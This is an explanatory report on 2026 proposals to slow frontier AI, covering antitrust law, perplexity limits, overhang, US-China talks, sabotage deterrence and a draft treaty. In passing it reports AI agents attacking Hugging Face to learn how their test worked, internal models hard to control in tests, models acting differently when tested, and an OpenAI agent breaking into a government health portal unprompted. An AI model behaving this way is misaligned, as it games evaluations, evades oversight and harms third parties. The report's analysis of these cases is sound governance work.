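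Anthropic committed only to the first step. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping a promise to slow down, though they wouldn't slow anyone down by themselves. In a stag hunt, knowing whether rivals are keeping their promise may be enough to make slowing down worthwhile.

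By Berkowitz's (2026) count in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk posted "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded publicly that day. The endorsements were far from equal, because OpenAI took on a specific obligation while Musk's post did not commit xAI to anything.

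### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 American law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the best-known example, but companies can also harm their customers by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

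A safety motive does not necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might design unsafe buildings. The court ruled that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

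Any company can still legally slow down on its own. Competitors can also usually share safety research and write technical standards together, as long as these aren't a cover for limiting competition. A joint limit on how fast companies improve their models, the part of Amodei's plan that would do the most to slow AI, carries the greatest legal risk.

Four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) on September 18, seeking triple damages and an injunction, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They argue that a slowdown could harm people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They don't argue that the safety concerns are fake.

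The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. According to the newsletter writer Vanderpool, they also cite earlier evidence, including a July statement in which senior employees of several companies admitted to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

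Praising an essay doesn't amount to agreeing to a restriction, and the companies have announced few restrictions, which makes the plaintiffs' case harder to prove. But the prospect of triple damages could still discourage the companies from agreeing on anything more definite.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver, writing that governments need only permit the talks, not join them. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would be too weak, because consumers and state governments could still sue. Real protection would require an act of Congress, either a new one or an existing one that provides for exemptions. In 2020, for example, the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under official supervision during the pandemic. A waiver for AI would also have to separate limits on training from agreements about prices or customers.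 It would not cover Europe, where, as Constantin notes, the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, rejected the request. He said Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wants product liability, the threat of lawsuits over harm, to discipline the companies instead of a system of official approvals.

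Sacks is right that neither company needs permission to slow down alone. But one that does may lose ground to its rivals, which is why Amodei wants to coordinate. Liability would help, since it would make racing more expensive for every company at once. It works less well for the largest dangers, because courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

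### What to limit

Even if companies were free to make a deal, they would still need to decide what to limit. They can measure training compute fairly easily, but better methods let a developer train a stronger model with the same amount.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from learning to predict text, so the loss could be a sign of new abilities that nobody is testing for yet. He wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements," and not to cross the first one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

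*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. That is a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 2.5 for GPT-4o. A limit on loss might constrain OpenAI soon, because Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that its loss has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach a limit 0.1 below its current loss in about eight months, instead of four and a half years at the old rate.

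Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4. Kaplan praised OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them:

- Loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning.
- Developers can change the figure by altering how they train the model or format the test.
- A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

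Four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. The capability scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

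Kaplan's third drawback may be the most serious. A limit that pushed companies to do more reinforcement learning could make accidents more likely even as it slowed pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting a good score, which can teach it to pursue the score by any available means. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to find out how their test worked.

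Companies also can't compare their losses directly, because each measures them on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, so the error per token is smaller. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model would seem to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Developers could fix this particular problem by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total error by the number of characters.

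It is harder to stop companies from gaming the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company that trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be unclear even to an honest auditor, such as a company that switched from next-token prediction to a different training objective.

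In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead limit the compute that a company spends on improving AI, including reinforcement learning and experiments as well as pretraining. It is hard to define which work counts. If all work counted, companies would have no compute left for safety research, but if safety research were exempt, they would be tempted to relabel other work as safety. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer to count too much as capabilities work rather than too little, and they ignore activities that use hardly any compute.

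### When overhang cancels a slowdown

During a slowdown, researchers can keep discovering better methods that the agreement stops them from using. These unused methods are a form of overhang that allows a fast jump in capability when the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues expect a limit on loss to create a large overhang unless companies also restrict their research on algorithms. Someone could also steal the methods or leak them to a developer outside the agreement.

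How much time the overhang cancels depends on how fast research continues and how far away the dangerous system was to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that all developers stop training stronger models for 12 months, and that afterward they need three months to build a model using everything they have learned. The table shows what happens to a system that would otherwise have been 4 or 24 months away:

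| Research progress during the pause | System due in 4 months | System due in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months later | 12 months later |
| Half the normal speed | 11 months later | 6 months later |
| Normal speed | 11 months later | No delay |
| 25% faster than normal | 11 months later | 3 months earlier |

Nobody can build the nearer system during the pause, however much they learn, so it arrives in month 15 at the earliest. The more distant system arrives on schedule if research continues at full speed, because developers will have caught up with the old trend long before month 24. In the last row, developers use the chips freed up by the pause to run more experiments, so they reach the more distant system sooner than they would have without a pause.

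A pause on training alone would therefore delay a superhuman AI researcher by almost a year if it were due in early 2027, but might not delay one due in the 2040s at all. To delay a system that far off, companies would have to slow research too.

If lifting the limit lets a year's progress arrive in three months, evaluators have much less time to examine each new level of capability. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if this drawback outweighs the benefit of the extra time gained beforehand. Developers could also avoid the jump by lifting the limit gradually, or by never lifting it.

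Other ways of slowing down leave an overhang as well. If companies moved chips from research to serving customers, they could later move them back. If they delayed releases, they would still have stronger models internally. A limit on loss leaves less of an overhang than a limit on all capabilities, but only because it lets reinforcement learning continue, so it also slows progress less. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter AI despite the limit. They would still welcome Pachocki's proposal if a reasonable outsider judged compliance, since companies could add further limits later.

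### What the companies have done since

Since September, the companies have become more open, but there is much less evidence that they have slowed down. OpenAI paused work on its strongest models that month, and in November it published loss figures that competitors could use to judge its progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

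Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access similar to its own risk assessment staff's. METR's assessment of the company, from which Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, gives some idea of what this might achieve. Evaluators who can see everything but publish only part of it may be enough to reassure a regulator, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to take more on trust.

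On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who opposes a slowdown. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions a planned ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Independent audits could support a later slowdown, but the accord doesn't appear to require companies to slow down.

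The companies have meanwhile kept releasing stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a huge improvement in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. These releases don't prove that the companies broke their word, because Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. But neither company has said how fast it would have gone otherwise, so outsiders can't tell whether either has slowed down. A numerical limit would solve that problem, but in early December the two companies were still discussing what to measure.

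On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these stronger models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Anthropic added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It also doesn't slow development much if the company's researchers can use the model to build the next one.

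### Whether the obstacle is a lack of trying

Five months before Amodei's proposal, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questioned the common view that coordination is extremely hard. Grace noted that the people supposedly trapped in the race while warning about it include Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who are rich, powerful and unusually good at getting others to cooperate. If these four agreed to pause, she thought they could probably bring in the other people they needed and work out how to check compliance. She also suggested that at least one of them could get in touch with China's leader.

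Grace turned out to be partly right. In September, leaders who rarely agree backed the same idea within a day, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment without waiting for the law to change. But it is easy to agree that everyone should slow down. Accepting a limit that delays a company's own next model is harder, and the leaders would have to do it while investors expect growth and a lawsuit is under way. These obstacles are real, but the leaders may still not have tried as hard as they could.

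Critics suspect that the companies have other motives for proposing a joint slowdown. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." According to 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, Sacks regards Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly that is using safety to bargain with the government. Each company spends enormous sums to keep up with the other, so slowing down together would let both earn more from the models they already have. Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

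The charge fits some rules better than others. Anthropic could afford costly audits more easily than a start-up could. A limit on how low a model's loss can go would instead work against the leaders, because it would stop them first and let everyone behind them catch up.

Even if the critics are right that the companies' motive is profit, a profitable slowdown would still slow development, and the companies would have more reason to keep to it. As with any cartel, the danger is that outsiders would take their business. The four companies that endorsed a slower pace are fewer than half of the frontier developers, and the leading Chinese developers are only some months behind.

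## Whether the United States and China could agree to slow down

If American companies slowed down together, Chinese developers could win their customers and eventually overtake them. Only a deal between the two governments could bind both sides. Whether they would make one depends partly on whether both are racing for superintelligence, which is less clear than politicians in Washington suggest.

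### Whether there is a race

American officials have talked about a race for years. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

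Trump has also made official statements about superintelligence harder to interpret. *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, reports that on September 29 he ordered the US government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. An American official who mentions "super intelligence" may therefore mean any AI.

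China's government has published much more about using AI than about building AI that surpasses human ability. Its 2017 plan aims for world leadership in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to discuss global rules that keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This is an easy position for China to take because it is behind, and common rules could restrain the United States more.

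Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is largely a story told by Americans. He finds little evidence that the Chinese state is pursuing superintelligence to dominate its rivals, and notes that the story helps American companies argue against regulation. He also fears that the story could come true, because Beijing may start its own program if it concludes that Washington wants superintelligence for military dominance.

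People who believe the United States and China are racing to build AGI can reply that China has not ignored it. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI." Alibaba's chief executive calls superintelligence his company's ultimate aim, and the state could take over such a project. Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that Beijing would make an all-out effort once it understood what AGI could do. Also, a secret program wouldn't appear in published plans.

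On present evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the Chinese state and his critics are right about some Chinese companies. This makes a deal a little easier, because a government that hasn't begun a national sprint would only have to promise not to start one. It would still have to restrain its companies.

### The gap in models and chips

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. By another measure the gap has narrowed. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the best Chinese models scored about 3% below their American rivals in October, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Such percentages can exaggerate how much China has caught up, because scores bunch together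 as the leading models approach full marks. They also leave out the stronger models that American companies reportedly keep for internal use.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The 7% figure compares single sites rather than national totals, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

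The United States has been trying to maintain that gap. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Commerce Department tightened its export controls in mid-November, including on overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced chip China can buy with a license is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, offering to sell more H200s would give Washington little leverage in a negotiation.

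Chinese developers can stay close with much less compute partly because a follower needs less than the leader did to reach the same capability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, as Epoch has estimated, a developer seven months behind needs about a third as much as the leader did. Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation. In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of this, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

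Compute could matter more once AI does most of the research, since a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers. A Chinese lag of seven months today could then become much longer.

Chinese companies don't need to match the best American models to win customers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report that lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the users of Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to customize. The House chairmen want to bar these models from federal contract work. But no government can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a slowdown agreement would have to cover strong models before their release.

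### How long the United States could slow down alone

A simple calculation shows how much time the American lead could buy. Measure both countries' progress against the American pace before the slowdown. If the United States is ahead by a certain number of months of progress, then:

months until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (China's pace − American pace during the slowdown)

With a lead of seven months, the formula gives:

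| China's pace | United States stops | United States at half speed | United States at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125% | 5.6 months | 9.3 months | 14 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 75% | 9.3 months | 28 months | Lead never shrinks |
| 50% | 14 months | Lead never shrinks | Lead grows |

The gentler slowdown in the second row lasts longer but causes no more delay than a complete stop. After 14 months at half speed, American developers have made seven months of progress, so they are seven months behind their old schedule, just as they would be after stopping for seven months. If China keeps up the old American pace, the United States can delay superintelligence by at most the length of its lead before China draws level.

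Amodei hoped that pacing would provide one or two extra years. The United States could gain one year by slowing down alone only if its lead were longer than it seems or China were slower. If China moved at 75% speed, running at half speed for 28 months would delay American developers by 14 months. Strict chip controls might hold China to that pace, but they would also make Beijing more suspicious of any slowdown Washington proposed.

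The real figures could be quite different. Epoch's range for the lead runs from four to 14 months. A four-month lead would allow a stop of only four months, while a 14-month lead would double every time in the table. A government that wanted to stay at least three months ahead would have to resume sooner. China's pace could also change in response to a stop. Its developers would have fewer new American models to copy, which would slow them down. But they would also see a chance to overtake, and their government might give them more money to do it.

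### From refusal to dialogue

Trump did not want to give up any of the US lead. On September 13, the day after Amodei published his proposal, he conceded that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but said that "negative forces" were warning about things that wouldn't happen. The next day he called the danger "a hoax" in a phone call broadcast to a technology conference, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His administration had the power to restrict AI, and in June had used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks.

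In *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, Hsiao (2026) reports that Trump called the slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China. European governments said halting AI was not an option.

Trump had a point that a slowdown by American companies alone would help China catch up. The Chinese suspicion makes more sense for a joint slowdown, because if both countries stopped where they were, the United States would stay ahead for as long as the deal lasted. If they agreed on a cap on capability, the United States would reach it first, but China could then catch up. The United States would presumably prefer the freeze and China the cap, though they would have less to disagree about if the gap between them were narrower.

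The two governments had already talked about AI. They agreed on a dialogue in 2023 and held one meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in principle to resume talks in May 2026.

In September CNN reported that a chatbot used by American intelligence analysts had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. According to CCTV, forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the report. Huxiu's commentary identified the ship as Chinese. Neither government has publicly linked the near miss to the talks that followed.

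Days later, Chinese and American officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump during a round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side. Holding the dialogue within trade talks gives it a direct route to both leaders, but also makes AI one item on an agenda of tariffs and investment.

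At the United Nations that week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and that Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Neither Finland nor Norway has a frontier developer to slow down, so their declaration matters mainly as pressure on the countries that do.

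Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On September 25 the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. It also announced another exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't define an incident. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's new term, "super intelligence," but the Chinese announcement still used "artificial intelligence" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The dialogue's American name therefore doesn't show that the two governments discussed AI beyond human ability.

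Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, quickly warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance." At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expected something between cooperation and unrestrained competition. He thought technical exchanges could help both sides test for loss of control, such as a model behaving differently because it recognizes a test. Asked whether arms control was a suitable framework, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, replied, "The short answer is no." China Daily reports that he cited different perceptions of the risk and a lack of the data that such negotiations need.

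### What the November round produced

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, had told CCTV more than a month earlier that he understood the channel was already running.

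The main result Bessent announced afterward was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

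The military agreement extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to major operations, which could prevent a war neither side wanted. But it has almost no effect on when superintelligence arrives, because a country could keep a human in charge of every strike and still train stronger models as fast as its chips allowed.

Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Such rules would be closer to a slowdown, particularly if a model had to pass difficult tests before its developer could use it internally. Trump and Xi will have another chance to discuss them at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

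Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes a proposal covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, but the proposal's four topics don't include a limit on capability or speed.

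Burnham also has to persuade the United States, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI, to accept the compact. China would probably support it more readily, since Xi and Wang have both called for human control. A text that both countries could sign might have to be vague. Even so, independent checks would be useful for a later slowdown, because each government would want to know what the other's developers were doing before it slowed its own.

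### Deterrence by sabotage

States might hold each other back without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that they can do so by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

A state that races to build superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it succeeds, or harm them along with everyone else if it loses control of the system. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project. They could probably do so, because it would depend on large data centers, a great deal of electricity and many employees whom spies could recruit. A state that expects its rivals to stop such a project has little reason to begin one.

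Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks escalate from spying to covert sabotage that makes training runs fail, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally to bombs or missiles. They argue that MAIM already describes the great powers' situation, and that these powers should make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centers away from cities.

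MAIM is meant to deter a bid for dominance, so everyone could still approach superintelligence gradually as long as nobody pulled far ahead.

Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not detect a sprint in time. Satellites can find data centers, but they can't show that researchers have discovered a method that needs far fewer chips. A state might miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to find what satellites miss, since frontier developers are poorly defended against foreign intelligence services. That is plausible today, but would become less so if developers tightened their security, which both governments have reason to want.

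Deterrence also needs a line that everyone recognizes. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrast AI with nuclear war, where a launch is unmistakable. AI improves a little at a time, so a rival could always put off acting until the next model. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work despite some ambiguity. A natural place to draw the line would be at AI that does AI research with little or no human involvement.

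That line would be hard to apply. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could estimate the company's speed-up only within a wide range. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgment from fragments of stolen information. OpenAI openly aims to build an automated AI researcher. If Beijing thought this line was worth defending by force, it would have good reason to say so in advance. So far, it has publicly responded by asking for joint rules.

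Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), worry that MAIM could lead to escalation. Mutual assured destruction discouraged a first strike because the victim could strike back, whereas MAIM depends on striking first, before the other side's AI is ready. The target might retaliate, particularly if the attack hit its power grid. It could also restore a damaged model from backups, in which case the attacker would have risked a war for a short delay.

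The proposed ladder is meant to reduce this danger by letting states begin with quiet sabotage that damages one project and kills nobody. But quiet sabotage is hard to distinguish from an accident. CCTV reports that in June an OpenAI agent that was gathering medical data broke into an Australian government health portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. Nobody at OpenAI had told it to. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese developer's servers, the intrusion would look like the early steps of the ladder, and China might respond with sabotage of its own. An incident channel could prevent a conflict if somebody answered it and the other side believed the explanation.

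## What a treaty would forbid and how it could be checked

A government that relies on sabotage or an incident channel has to guess what its rival's developers are doing, whereas under a treaty it could send inspectors. The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development, but researchers have drafted treaties that would do so and designed ways to check compliance. This work is relevant to premise 4, that governments won't reach an enforceable agreement in time, because governments can't enforce a treaty unless they can check compliance.

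The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit led by Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. The draft calls for a halt that could last decades.

### The draft, article by article

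Article I bars each country from building superintelligence and requires it to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the article also treats any unauthorized work above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Under Article III, the United States and China run the treaty through an Executive Council, on which each has a veto. A technical body writes the detailed rules. In an emergency its director can change the limits for 30 days without waiting for the council.

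Article IV limits the number of operations a developer may use for training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in advance, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

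OpenAI used about 20 times as much computing power for GPT-4 in 2023 as the ceiling allows, so nobody could train a new model of that size. Companies could keep running existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would rather limit an AI's abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They set the ceiling low because better training methods could produce more capable models with the same computing power, and they describe all their numbers as guesses.

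Older models have a separate limit because a treaty couldn't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but it could stop people from improving them much.

Articles V to VII cover chips. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories. If they couldn't tell what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

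Articles VIII and IX restrict research, and Article X covers intelligence, whistleblowers and "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. A country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other, but the veto is still a serious gap because the treaty is meant mainly to restrain those two countries.

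The remaining articles deal with disputes, the use of force, tests of new models, amendments and withdrawal.

### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. They expect nearly every other country to join if those two lead. Only members could buy AI chips and the machines for making them, which would be a strong incentive to join because almost no country can make advanced chips by itself.

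If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Article XII allows them, as a last resort, to sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The attacker would have to publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

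Only members promise not to retaliate against such an attack, so the threat is credible against a weak outsider but much less so against one with nuclear weapons. Against the United States or China, Article XII adds little to the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues think already exists.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or making them permanently unusable. A government that wanted to race to build superintelligence would be unlikely to agree to that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They suggest that governments could add stronger measures, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

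### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are being used as their owners say, and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips. A cheater will exploit whichever job the inspectors do worse, so doing one perfectly is not enough.

Inspectors would start the search for undeclared chips at the factories that make them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips need. Inspectors at these few places could count new chips and follow each one to a registered data center. China's own chip industry is growing, so inspectors would need access to its factories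 too.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Governments could require owners to report them and then compare the reports with sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips this way (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). Smuggled chips don't show up in legitimate sales records, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

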